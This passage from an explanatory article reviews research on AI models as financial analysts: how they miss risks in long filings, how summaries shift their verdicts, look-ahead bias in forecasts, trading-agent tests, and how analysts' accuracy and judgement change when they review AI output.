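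The notes usually left out the risk because the model had limited space for notes on each chunk and filled it with whatever came first, usually revenue, expenses and cash. The risk was missing in all 24 tests with short documents and in 21 of 24 with the longest, so the agent that gave the verdict usually had no chance to consider it. Some notes broke off mid-sentence, so a system with higher limits might do better.

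A targeted question works only if somebody knows to ask it. A firm can put covenants and lawsuits on a standard list, but the list won't contain a risk that nobody expected. Restating a risk may also lead the model to give it too much weight against everything else in the report. In the short filing, the restatement raised the risk's influence from 3.2 to 12.6 points, and the experiment doesn't show which figure is closer to the right one.

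The risk kept more of its influence on stronger models as filings grew longer. At 128,000 tokens, the larger Qwen3.5 model responded to it about as much as the primary model did at 2,000. Qwen 3.8 Max, a commercial model, raised its estimate of the company's chance of default within a year by 6.1 points when the risk appeared in the shortest filing and by 3.2 points in the longest. With only twelve companies, that decline could be chance. Letting this model reason for longer did not restore the risk's influence in long filings and reduced it in short ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper commercial model, also had trouble finding the risk, retrieving it for only seven of twelve companies at the longest length. Liu and Liu did not test the models at the top of Vals AI's table, and those models may have a smaller gap, or none, at the length of an ordinary annual report.

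### When a summary changes the verdict

Many systems condense documents because shorter text is cheaper to process. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this changes the resulting decision. The study used the management discussion from 300 quarterly reports and the transcripts of 297 earnings calls, all from large US companies. Language models condensed each text to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

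Language models also made the decisions, and no human analyst took part. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the text pointed to a loss of more than 5% on the share, a gain of more than 5%, or something in between over the next quarter. The models had to ignore the share price and valuation, and their instructions described the task as "not a full investment recommendation". The study therefore measures changes in how a model reads one document. An investment firm would normally combine that reading with other evidence before recommending anything.

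Averaged over the two models, the most likely outcome changed for 31.5% of the reports and 24.9% of the calls when a summary replaced the full text. It changed for 7.0% and 5.7% when the models read the same full text again. Gemini's results were less steady, with the outcome changing for 11.0% of the reports and 8.8% of the calls on a second reading. With summaries, its rates were 33.0% and 23.9%, well above what chance variation would produce.

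A summary can change a model's verdict without containing a false statement. Caveats, comparisons and other qualifying facts made up 25% of the facts in the reports but 9% in the summaries. In an earnings call, the defence company Lockheed Martin said its opportunity in Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. One model's summary listed Golden Dome among the "main new upside". Another model's summary kept the uncertainty and included a warning about older programmes. Gemini gave a positive verdict when it read the first summary, but a neutral one when it read the second or the full transcript.

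Lee and colleagues then added the missing qualifications back to summaries that had changed the verdict on a report. This restored the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added background or random facts. Missing qualifications are therefore one of several causes of changed verdicts. Telling the summarising model to keep such qualifications cut Gemini's rate of changed verdicts from 33.0% to 21.3% on reports, but only from 23.9% to 22.2% on calls.

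The choice of summarising model mattered too. Lee and colleagues compared four, and any two of them led to different recommendations on about a quarter of the documents. A firm that replaces its summarising model may therefore change its recommendations without changing the model that makes them.

A summary that changes a model's verdict may improve it. Lee and colleagues use the verdict on the full text as their standard, but Liu and Liu's experiment shows that a model can read a long text and give an important risk no weight. Lee and colleagues also report some evidence from a commercial forecasting product that a good summary can help. Simple summaries made the product's predictions of share returns worse, but summaries that an agent had checked against the source improved the correlation between predicted and actual returns by 8.3% compared with the full text. They withhold the absolute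 figures, so it is unclear whether the gain was large enough to matter to an investor.

### What a correct quotation proves

A correct quotation proves that the words are in the filing, but not that the system took the right number from the quoted line or that its notes kept the sentence that qualifies it. It is also no evidence that the quoted fact affected the recommendation. An AI analyst that quotes Norfield's covenant correctly and recommends keeping the shares might have recommended the same if the filing had contained no covenant.

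A better test is to change the fact and run the analysis again. The fund's manager could raise Norfield's debt cap from 3.5 times earnings to 6, which would remove most of the danger, and see whether the recommendation or the estimated risk changes. Because verdicts vary from one run to the next, the manager would need to run each version several times. If the results change, the covenant mattered, though the manager must still judge whether it mattered enough. Otherwise, it probably played little part. The manager also has to know which fact to change. Liu and Liu had planted the risk themselves, but a manager has to find it in the filing or ask someone who has read it.

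## How machine forecasts compare with those of human analysts

A recommendation can reflect every relevant fact in a filing and still be wrong. Researchers have compared AI forecasts with those of human analysts and simple statistical models, and have measured the profit a trader could have made from them after costs. Success on one measure is little evidence of success on the others. Analysts can be less accurate than a fixed rule, and a trader earns nothing from an accurate forecast if the share price already reflects it. The best-known result in AI's favour came from a comparison with analysts, and its authors have since withdrawn it.

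### The GPT-4 study and its withdrawal

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave companies' accounts to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall the following year. For each company, the researchers supplied two years of balance sheets and three years of income statements in a standard format. They removed names and dates so that the model could not recall what had happened. They also left out all the text that normally accompanies the figures.

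The researchers tried two prompts. The simple one asked for a prediction without explaining how to reach it. The other told the model to follow the steps an analyst would: describe notable changes in the accounts, calculate financial ratios (writing out each formula first), explain what the ratios meant for the business, and then use all this to forecast an "increase" or "decrease", with a paragraph of reasons. The model also had to classify the change as large, moderate or small, and report its confidence in the forecast.

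The full sample contained 150,678 sets of annual accounts from 15,401 companies, covering 1968 to 2021. The comparison with analysts used 39,533 of these, all from 1983 onwards and from companies that at least three analysts followed. Because analysts forecast the amount of earnings rather than the direction of change, Kim and colleagues took the median forecast and counted it as an "increase" if it was above the previous year's earnings.

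| Forecaster | Sample | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: same direction as last year | Companies with analysts | 49.11% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | Companies with analysts | 52.33% |
| Analysts, within a month of the results | Companies with analysts | 52.71% |
| Analysts, four to six months after the results | Companies with analysts | 56.58% |
| GPT-4, stepwise prompt | Companies with analysts | 60.35% |
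| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | All companies | 52.94% |
| Neural network trained for this task | All companies | 60.45% |
| GPT-4, stepwise prompt | All companies | 60.31% |

GPT-4 also beat the analysts who made their forecasts later, when they could read one or two more quarterly reports. SiliconANGLE reported in *Research shows OpenAI's GPT-4 outperforms humans in financial statement analysis* (May 2024) that the model surpassed the best human analysts, but added in the headline that sceptics weren't convinced.

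Nikolaev withdrew the paper on 20 February 2025. According to the withdrawal notice, a co-author had found inconsistencies in the data and analyses while trying to replicate earlier results, and the withdrawal is temporary, pending a review. A policy brief on the same research, *Large language models and the future of financial analysis*, is also offline for revision. In October 2025 Nikolaev withdrew *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), a paper by the same three researchers on ChatGPT's summaries of company reports, because a co-author could not reproduce its key results by following the described method.

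The GPT-4 study appeared to have no revised version or independent replication by late 2026. Its authors have not said which figures are affected, so its numbers are best treated as neither confirmed nor refuted.

### What the analysts' score was worth

Even if the figures hold up in the review, they make GPT-4's forecasts look better than they are. Earnings rose in about 55.5% of all cases, and the share was similar among companies that analysts covered. Predicting an increase every time would therefore have been more accurate than both the analysts' first forecasts and the logistic regression. GPT-4 was nearly eight percentage points more accurate than the analysts, but it would have been only about five points more accurate than this rule.

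Scoring forecasts only on direction is also a crude way to judge an analyst's work. Suppose a company earned $1.00 a share last year and earns $1.01 this year. An analyst who forecast $0.99 was out by two cents and scores zero, while one who forecast $2.00 scores full marks. Investors usually need to know the size of the change. Norfield breaches its covenant if its earnings fall from 100 million to 93 million but not if they fall to 96 million, so the fund cannot tell from a correct forecast of "decrease" whether to expect a breach.

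Kim and colleagues dealt more carefully with another problem. Analysts often forecast adjusted earnings, which leave out unusual items, but the study scored all forecasts against official earnings. The two measures moved in the same direction in about 90% of cases, and removing the exceptions did not change the results much.

The neural network is the more important comparison for the claim that language models are good forecasters. It is an older kind of program, built for the task, that used 59 financial measures and was trained only on the five years before each forecast. It was as accurate as GPT-4. GPT-4 did have practical advantages, because it needed no training on the accounts and wrote out an analysis. When the researchers trained a neural network on both those analyses and the accounts, accuracy rose to 63.16%.

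They also reported a 94% correlation between GPT-4's forecasts and those of a neural network that saw only its written analyses. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 based its forecasts on the analyses. The correlation shows that the analyses contained enough information to predict the forecasts, but it could also arise if the model reached its forecast first and wrote an analysis to match.

Other studies have found less favourable results. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and others in which GPT, working from companies' earnings press releases, predicted earnings less accurately than sell-side analysts. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), written for Spain's securities regulator, tested stock predictions by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity using a simple question, a structured prompt and step-by-step reasoning. It found recurring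 failures, including financial misconceptions and early mistakes carried into later steps, which is a risk of stepwise prompts even though they can help organise the work.

### Where analysts kept an advantage

GPT-4 and the analysts tended to fail on the same companies. Both did worse on small companies, but size affected GPT-4's error rate almost twice as much. The analysts also coped better with companies that had made a loss or had volatile earnings. Kim and colleagues suggest that the analysts had soft information about these companies, meaning knowledge that is not in the accounts. For example, a loss from closing one bad factory can look the same in an income statement as a loss from departing customers, but an analyst who has spoken to management may know which it was.

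Combining human and machine forecasts should help if each contains information the other lacks. Kim and colleagues tested this with a regression that predicted whether earnings would rise. GPT-4's forecast, with controls for year and industry, explained 7.0% of the variation in outcomes. Adding the analysts' forecast raised this to 8.9%, and both forecasts contributed, though most of the variation remained unexplained. GPT-4's forecast carried more weight where the analysts disagreed with one another or were likely to be biased, and the analysts' forecast carried more where bias was likely to be low. If this pattern holds, a fund could use it to decide when to rely more on each forecast.

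Like the rest of the study, these results can no longer be relied on, but the idea of combining people and machines does not depend on them. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang, 2024), published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, had examined the two together. Kim and colleagues place that work in a literature that relied on specialised models, so it is a poor guide to how a general-purpose language model would perform. Cao and colleagues have released their code with stand-in data, so other researchers can inspect the method but need the original data to reproduce the findings.

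### How a model can "forecast" the past

Look-ahead bias is the error of testing a forecast with a model whose training data already include the outcome. Suppose a model's training data run to the end of 2025, its training cutoff. A tester gives the model Norfield's accounts for 2023 and asks what will happen in 2024. Norfield breached its covenant that year and newspapers reported it, so the training data may include those reports. The model predicts a breach and cites the thin margin in the accounts. This looks like good analysis, but the model may have drawn on the reports, and it would have none to draw on if the fund asked about 2027.

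A small amount of memory can produce a respectable score. If a model remembers a share *m* of the outcomes and gets a share *s* of the others right, then

*measured accuracy = m + (1 − m) × s*

A model that has memorised 20 of 100 outcomes and guesses the other 80 at 50-50 odds will get about 60 right, but its accuracy on new cases will be 50%.

Telling a model to ignore later events or hiding the company's name does not reliably stop it from using what it learned in training about what happened next. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), a test for this problem, describes how models can recall prices and earnings from training, recognise a company from other clues after its name is removed, and confuse what people knew at different dates. Many people, for example, would recognise Kodak's share price in July 2020 without the name.

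Kim and colleagues had reasons to think that memorisation did not explain their result. Figures without a name or a year are harder to recognise than a news story. GPT-4's accuracy also dropped sharply in 1974, 2008–09 and 2020, when an oil shock, a financial crisis and a pandemic surprised forecasters. A model that had memorised data from those years should have done better in them. They also held back accounts from 2022 to test predictions of 2023 earnings, which came after the model's training cutoff. The argument is sensible, but its evidence comes from the analyses now under review.

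Levy (2025), in *Caution Ahead*, is more sceptical about this kind of research in general. He concludes from a series of experiments that much of AI's apparent superiority in accounting and finance comes from artefacts of the models. He blames very poor numerical reasoning and significant look-ahead bias in commercial models, and argues that the bias may explain a large part of their predictive success. Poor numerical reasoning is less of a concern now that AI agents can use a program for calculations. Look-ahead bias remains a concern because each new model has a later training cutoff and has seen more of the history on which researchers might test it.

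### Measuring what a model remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, found a way to measure memory directly. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, a company's name, its ticker (the short code for its shares) and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Since the question contained no news and no accounts, a confident answer had to come from training. Their measure of recall is the probability the model gives to the two definite answers:

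*recall = P(up) + P(down)*

In July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% at one point the next day. Given only the company's name, ticker and the date, the model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". Average recall was well above zero for the years covered by the model's training data, which ended in December 2023, and fell almost to zero in 2024.

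A model may remember an outcome without using it, so Gao and colleagues then checked whether recall affected real forecasts. They had the model classify news headlines as good, neutral or bad for the share, and estimated

*next-day return = b₁ × signal + b₂ × recall + b₃ × (signal × recall) + error*

If *b₃* is positive, the model's reading of the news predicts returns better when its recall is higher. Slides for the study, under its earlier title *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, describe a sample of 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. A one-step better signal, such as "good" instead of "neutral", was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. That effect grew by 0.067 percentage points, about a third, when recall was one standard deviation higher. In a second test, the model used transcripts of earnings calls to predict capital spending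 two quarters later, and the same increase in recall strengthened its signal by about 12%.

Part of this could arise because widely reported events, which are easier to remember, may also have the headlines that point most clearly to the next day's price. But memory must also contribute, because the direction the model recalled predicted returns even when it was given no headline.

The added effect disappeared for the 7,568 headlines from 2024, as expected if memory had caused it. This check is not decisive, because recall was close to zero for nearly all of these headlines, which left little variation from which to estimate its effect. Gao and colleagues describe the bias as specific to the model, the prompt and the quantity being forecast, so a firm has to test its own system. They do not conclude that investors should discard AI forecasts.

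### A test before 598 earnings announcements

In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (November 2026), Wang tested AI agents on a harder task, predicting how a share's price would move after an upcoming earnings announcement. This differs from predicting earnings because a share can fall on good results if investors expected better ones.

The test covered 598 announcements by 56 large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. An agent received recent headlines and prices, the results of similar companies that had already reported, data on short selling (bets that a share will fall) and, in some versions, trades by company insiders. It decided two trading days before the market reacted, and any position closed at the end of the reaction day. Wang ran every case twice, once with the company's name and dates shown and once with both hidden. He compared the agents with simple rules, including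 one that bought before every announcement, and with a logistic regression on the same numbers.

The study tested four models on the whole sample: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. It also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 49 recent announcements. Llama 3.2 3B is very small, with three billion parameters, and Flash and Haiku are their makers' cheaper lines. The study included none of the models that led Vals AI's table of analyst tasks in October, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

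The agents predicted the direction of the reaction correctly in 47.3% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the model and the version. With 598 cases, a score of at least 54.2% is unlikely to be due to chance. Only four of 28 versions reached that threshold, all with the company's name visible. The logistic regression scored 53.8%. Splitting the decision into stages did not help, although Kim and colleagues had reported a large gain from their stepwise prompt.

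Wang then gave GPT-5.6 Luna only the ticker and the dates. It predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. Its score over the whole sample was 57.9%, better than any agent given the headlines and the data. The score before the cutoff is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop is less certain, because only 137 announcements came after the cutoff, and the 5.9-point difference has a margin of error of nine or ten points on a simple calculation.

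The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash were the clearest sign that memory can produce apparent profit. Before the model's cutoff, its multi-stage agent earned an average of $32.60 per announcement when given the company's name and $1.40 when not, with a full position set at $10,000. After the cutoff, the agent given the name lost an average of $25.50. A firm that tested this agent only on old, named announcements would have adopted a strategy that later lost money.

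### Evidence that memory does not explain everything

For the other three models that ran on the full sample, seeing the name changed the result by no more than $7 per announcement on the same scale, both before and after the cutoff. Wang therefore found that GPT-5.6 Luna had memorised the outcomes but that its trading agent made little use of them. The size of the bias in one system can't be used to predict its size in another.

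Seeing a company's name can also help a model for legitimate reasons. In a second test, Wang's agents decided whether to buy a share after bad news had pushed it down by at least 3%. Agents that saw the name usually picked better shares than those that did not, and for the multi-stage agents this advantage did not shrink after the training cutoff. After its cutoff, Claude Haiku 4.5's picks beat its blind picks by 2.43 percentage points over 20 trading days when it saw the names, although the uncertainty was large. Analysts are expected to use what they know about a company. Hiding the name removes that knowledge along with any memory of how the share performed, so a blind test can make a model look worse than it is.

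Some favourable results come from tests on data the model could not have been trained on. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), whose method Gao and colleagues followed, used headlines from after the model's cutoff and found that ChatGPT's scores predicted the next day's returns. The effect was stronger after bad news and among small companies. Wang also cites a system by Koijen and Levy that reads earnings calls and explains the share's movement on the day of the announcement, using a real-time sample to avoid look-ahead bias. In both cases the model interprets published information, which is also mostly what an AI analyst does when it reads a filing. These results therefore support using AI to interpret announcements more than to predict them.

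### Whether a good forecast makes money

A forecast has to be right often enough to pay for the trades it prompts. If a share moves by the same amount *v* whether the forecast is right or wrong, *p* is the share of correct forecasts and *c* is the cost of buying and selling, the average profit per trade is

*profit = (2p − 1) × v − c*

If shares move 1% and each trade costs 0.1%, a forecaster who is right 55% of the time makes no profit on average. Larger moves leave more profit after costs at the same accuracy, which is one reason to trade around earnings announcements. In Wang's data, shares moved 2.7 times as much at announcements as on an ordinary day.

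Kim and colleagues reported that a portfolio based on GPT-4's forecasts earned more than 12% a year beyond what its exposure to common market factors would explain. The investment newsletter CXO Advisory pointed out that this return was before costs. GPT-4 did particularly well on small companies, whose shares are usually more expensive to trade, so the net return could have been much lower.

Wang assumed trading costs of 0.1% for each purchase and sale combined. Buying before every announcement earned an average of $18.10 on a $10,000 position, with a gain of $71.20 in 2020 and a loss of $32.60 in 2026. The agents mostly did the same. Llama 3.2 3B bought before at least 589 of the 598 announcements in every version, and 97% of GPT-5.6 Luna's trades were purchases. After adjustment for market exposure, no agent reliably beat the rule of always buying, and none beat the logistic regression.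 An investor who had seen only the agents' 2020 returns could easily have credited good judgement for gains that came from a rising market.

The second test had a similar result. Gemini 3.5 Flash's multi-stage agent classified nearly every fall as an overreaction and bought 96% of the shares when it was given their names. No agent's choices were reliably better than buying all 409 shares.

Only 75 of the announcements came after every model's cutoff. One of 34 versions of the agents made a statistically significant profit on these announcements, from 17 trades. Wang considers one such success about what chance would produce. The sample is too small to rule out modest skill. It also covers only large companies, which many analysts follow and whose shares are probably among the hardest to predict better than the market does.

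Other tests of trading agents support the same conclusion. Wang cites FinSABER, in which the advantage of language-model strategies shrank as the test period grew, and Profit Mirage, in which agents' profits vanished after the models' training cutoffs. Live trading removes look-ahead bias because the outcome has not happened yet when the agent decides. The Alpha Arena contests used live trading, but they were too short to distinguish skill from luck.

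A fund could run its own test by recording an AI analyst's forecasts before results come out, then scoring them alongside forecasts from its human analysts and a simple rule. Distinguishing 55% accuracy from a coin toss takes about 400 independent forecasts. A manager with sixty holdings who asks for one forecast per company each quarter collects 240 a year, so the test would take nearly two years. By then the supplier may well have replaced the model, and the fund would have to start again with the new one.

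## What happens to analysts when they review instead of analyse

In many firms, an AI system gathers material or drafts a report and an analyst turns it into a forecast, although comparisons of machine and human forecasts treat the two as rivals. An analyst who studies Norfield unaided searches for evidence until more searching no longer seems worth the time. An analyst who reviews an AI system's work may instead start with far more evidence, and has to verify it, rank it by importance and reconcile the parts that conflict.

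Suppose the system returns 25 findings about Norfield, including a growing order book, rising steel prices and a competitor's profit warning. Even if all 25 are correct, the analyst still has to decide whether the competitor's trouble is a threat or an opportunity for Norfield, and then settle on one figure for next year's earnings. Five findings would be quicker to weigh, but they might not include the one that mattered.

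Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, argue that the difficulty may move from processing information to evaluating the model's output. They studied GPT's forecasts of earnings after companies had published their results. GPT concentrated on similar parts of the text to a person, but its forecasts were not always more accurate when it did so, and its skill with numbers varied a lot with the context. A reviewer therefore cannot infer from a sensible choice of evidence that the forecast is sound.

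### Richer reports and less accurate forecasts

Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, looked for the effects of this change in the work of US sell-side analysts. On 14 December 2023, FactSet, which sells financial data and software, announced an AI tool called Mercury. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary language, and it replies with figures, charts and explanations drawn from FactSet's databases. It can also assemble presentations. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra. FactSet's competitors Capital IQ and Bloomberg did not release comparable tools until November 2024 and April 2025, respectively.

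The researchers collected 162,862 reports published between January 2022 and October 2024. They dropped reports that only repeated an old forecast and teams that had not published both before and after Mercury's launch. This left 46,853 report-firm pairs (a report on two companies counts twice) from 413 teams at 21 brokerages. A language model counted the distinct sources, topics and analytical methods in each report. Two research assistants checked 198 passages and put the model's error rate at about 3% for sources, 11% for topics and 9% for methods.

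Xue and colleagues then compared reports that cited FactSet as a source with reports that did not:

*effect = (FactSet reports after − before) − (other reports after − before)*

Subtracting the change in the other reports removes trends that affected all analysts, such as the spread of ChatGPT. The full calculation also adjusts for the report's date, lasting differences between analysts, and yearly changes at each company and brokerage.

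| Measure | Change in FactSet reports relative to others |
|---|---|
| Information sources | +26% |
| Topics covered | +24% |
| Analytical methods | +21% |
| Chance of publication within three days of a company's results | +3.3 percentage points |
| Forecast accuracy relative to other analysts | −0.157 |
| Unusual trading in the share around publication | Down by 21% of the average |

Charts and forecasting methods increased most, by 29% and 27%, while methods for analysing past trends increased by 11%. The accuracy score needs some explanation:

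*accuracy = (median error of analysts covering the company − the analyst's own error) ÷ standard deviation of those analysts' errors*

If the median forecast of Norfield's earnings was wrong by 6 million and the standard deviation was 4 million, an analyst who was wrong by 4 million would score 0.5. A fall of 0.157 would then mean an extra error of about 0.6 million. The average score in the study was positive, at 0.435, because a new forecast is usually more accurate than those made over the previous three months. The fall was about a third of that average, so the typical FactSet report was still more accurate than the older forecasts.

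### Why the loss points to human attention

Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who had the least time or help for each forecast. Xue and colleagues measured this in three ways:

| Measure of workload | Change in accuracy, heavy load | Change in accuracy, light load |
|---|---|---|
| Many or few companies followed | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Small or large team | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Forecasts for several companies revised that day, or for only one | −0.205 | −0.066 |

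None of the changes under a light load was distinguishable from zero. The difference between heavy and light loads was fairly clear for the number of companies followed but less clear for the other two measures. The measures probably also overlap, since an analyst who follows many companies will more often revise several forecasts in a day. If so, they are not three independent confirmations.

Another possible explanation is that Mercury supplied bad information. To check this, the researchers used a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple tests. Its 66 inputs included the number of positive and negative signals in each report, the company's own figures and other analysts' recent forecasts. They trained it on 70% of the data, tested it on the rest and repeated this 100 times with different splits.

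In these tests, the analysts' accuracy score fell by 0.100 after Mercury's launch, while the program's rose by a statistically insignificant 0.018. The program also did no worse on reports by analysts with heavy workloads. Bad information in the reports should have harmed the program as well as the analysts. Xue and colleagues conclude that the information remained useful but that the analysts lacked the attention to process it.

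The program could also have ignored the reports. If it relied mainly on other analysts' forecasts and the company's figures, its accuracy would have held up even if the content of the reports had worsened. But a more direct check supports the researchers' reading. Positive and negative signals in FactSet reports predicted changes in earnings just as well after the launch as before. The researchers also concede that the program's training data included later outcomes, a form of look-ahead bias. This may have inflated its overall accuracy, but it doesn't readily explain why its accuracy held up on FactSet reports in particular.

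Other explanations found little support in the data. The reports had not become more repetitive or harder to read. If analysts had used the tool to skip their checks and publish sooner, the reports published soon after results would have shown an extra loss of accuracy, but they did not.

The researchers' explanation of how the overload works is less convincing. They scored each piece of evidence as pointing to higher earnings, lower earnings or neither, and found that FactSet reports contained slightly more conflicting evidence after the launch. Reports with more conflict were also less accurate. But multiplying the increase in conflict by the loss of accuracy associated with it gives a loss of about 0.004, less than 3% of the total fall in accuracy. Conflicting evidence can therefore explain very little of the fall, unless it harms busy analysts' accuracy much more than other analysts'.

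The random forest separates the quality of the information from what people did with it. A busy analyst might overlook the finding that mattered, or might notice it and accept the tool's emphasis without checking. The random forest would make neither mistake, so it can't show which one the analyst made.

### A study of citations

Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not who had used Mercury. They therefore count an analyst who copied a share price from FactSet in 2024 as exposed to the AI tool, and put one who used ChatGPT and cited Bloomberg in the comparison group. They argue that such mistakes make the effect look smaller than it is, which is right if the mistakes are unrelated to how hard a company is to forecast.

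The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% before the launch to nearly 50% after it. Analysts choose what to cite, and they may have turned to FactSet when a company had become hard to understand. Their reports would then contain more evidence and their forecasts would be less accurate, even without overload. Comparing reports on the same company within a year reduces this problem but does not remove it.

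The timing also casts some doubt on whether the tool explains the change. Reports citing FactSet were already much richer in the first quarter of 2024, weeks after the announcement. Yet by the end of FactSet's 2024 financial year, its preview programme for AI products had only just over 50 clients, including fund managers and wealth managers as well as banks. Many of the analysts who cited FactSet may not have had the tool that early, if at all.

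Two findings support a link to Mercury. Reports that cited Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ showed no similar change, so an industry-wide improvement in software does not explain it. Detection software also rated FactSet reports as more AI-like after Mercury's launch. Xue and colleagues describe their results as associations that plausibly reflect a causal effect, which seems about right. The study is good evidence that richer reports need not contain better forecasts, but weaker evidence that Mercury caused the change.

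### Gains from ChatGPT in Italy and at hedge funds

Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began on 31 March 2023 and lasted about a month, made it possible to test the opposite change, when analysts lose access to AI. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same company and could still use ChatGPT. Software that detects AI-written text indicated that the Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. They issued fewer forecasts than the foreign analysts, and forecast accuracy fell.

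The effects were stronger among analysts with a technical background and those whose earlier reports looked AI-assisted, as one would expect if ChatGPT had been helping them. The analysts also relied more on industry-wide information, perhaps because it takes less reading than the details of a single company. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, a sign that the market was working less well.

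Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a fund manager's summary of an earlier draft of this research, reports that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. That figure does not measure how much worse the analysts' forecasts were.

Xue and colleagues attribute the difference between the Italian result and their own to the kind of tool. A general chatbot mostly saves time on routine work such as summarising, which leaves more attention for the forecast. Mercury also supplies extra material, which takes up attention. The explanation is plausible, but neither study gave the same analysts both kinds of tool. The Italian analysts may also have done worse because they had suddenly lost a familiar tool. If so, a month was too short to show how well they could have worked without it.

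Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found gains in investment returns. They studied 644 hedge fund companies from 2016 to the third quarter of 2024, and inferred the use of AI from their trades. First they asked ChatGPT 14 questions about each company's earnings call, such as whether it expected revenue to rise. Then they calculated how much better they could explain a fund's trades if they added ChatGPT's answers to ordinary financial data:

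*reliance = share of trading explained with ChatGPT's answers − share explained without them*

After the new models became available, funds in the upper quarter on this measure had returns 2% to 4% a year higher than those in the lower quarter, after adjustment for common market factors. Before that, reliance did not predict returns, which suggests that the high-reliance funds had not simply always been better. Trades that agreed with ChatGPT's signals earned 2.57% a quarter on average, compared with 0.35% for trades that did not.

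The measure can still misclassify a fund that reaches ChatGPT's conclusions by itself as one that uses ChatGPT. Sheng and colleagues estimate that this happens with only about 2% of funds, and a survey of fund managers broadly confirmed their classification. The returns need more caution because the researchers calculated them from the shares that each company disclosed at the end of a quarter. This leaves out fees, trading costs and bets on falling prices, so clients did not necessarily earn the extra 2% to 4%.

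Investment companies other than hedge funds did not earn significantly more by using AI, and neither did small, young or less active hedge fund companies. Hedge funds that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT's release gained much more than others. Everyone could buy the same model, so the difference presumably came from their data and staff. But the study doesn't show what those staff did, because a fund would score highly on reliance whether its managers examined each signal or simply traded on it.

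### When reviewers accept a wrong answer

Reviewers with too many answers to check would cope better if they knew which ones to doubt. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. It distinguishes this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one defined operation but keeps control of the reasoning.

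Powell's *Cognitive surrender* recounts three experiments in which 1,372 participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

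Participants using the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. If it was right half the time, the average gain would be five points. Access to the chatbot raised participants' confidence by 11.7 points, even though about half its answers were faulty.

Participants accepted 73.2% of the wrong answers. In about one case in five, they rejected the wrong answer and found the right one, and in the remaining cases they rejected it but still failed. The 73.2% figure overstates the harm, because the puzzles are meant to mislead and some people would have got them wrong anyway, so the 15-point drop is the better measure. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on reasoning ability were less likely to.

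Puzzles are very different from company accounts. A participant could have checked the price of the ball in a few seconds, but no analyst can check a forecast of Norfield's earnings until the company reports, so deference might be stronger in finance. It might also be weaker, because analysts know their companies and have reputations to protect. The closest evidence on professionals comes from an experiment with management consultants, summarised by Sisodia. On a task chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it, consultants who used the model were less likely to find the right answer than those who did not.

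In a survey by Christ, Kim and Yip that Xue and colleagues cite, 55% of analysts had concerns about AI's accuracy or bias, and only 9% reported that it improved their forecasts. In a survey by Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 54% of investors who use generative AI were worried about its reliability. But doubting AI in general doesn't help a reviewer identify which of 25 findings is wrong. Checking them all takes time, so accepting most of them can be reasonable if the system is usually right.

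Deferring to a model does more damage when its errors all go in the same direction. Powell describes research by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for investment advice. The resulting portfolios were too concentrated in particular regions and industries, followed recent trends and had high costs. Instructions to avoid these biases helped only partly. If many analysts accepted similar advice, averaging their forecasts would no longer cancel out their mistakes, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

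### How future reviewers learn to judge

Reviewing also depends on knowledge that people used to acquire by doing the analysis. Solomon, in *The apprenticeship gap*, argues that routine work trained junior analysts as well as producing the analysis. Juniors learned what looked unusual by rebuilding accounts and reconciling figures. They learned from their mistakes which assumptions mattered, and from senior colleagues' questions to distrust a plausible argument. An analyst who has once worked through a loan agreement by hand will know to ask whether the agreement lets Norfield add one-off costs back to its earnings, but someone who has only read AI summaries may not.

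Solomon, a chief investment officer who chairs the education committee of the UK's professional body for investment analysts, says AI can make it harder for managers to tell who is ready for more responsibility. Managers used to see from a muddled draft what its author had not understood, but AI can turn the same muddle into a polished memo. If firms stop training people to judge, those people will not gain judgement simply by being appointed later to approve the AI's work.

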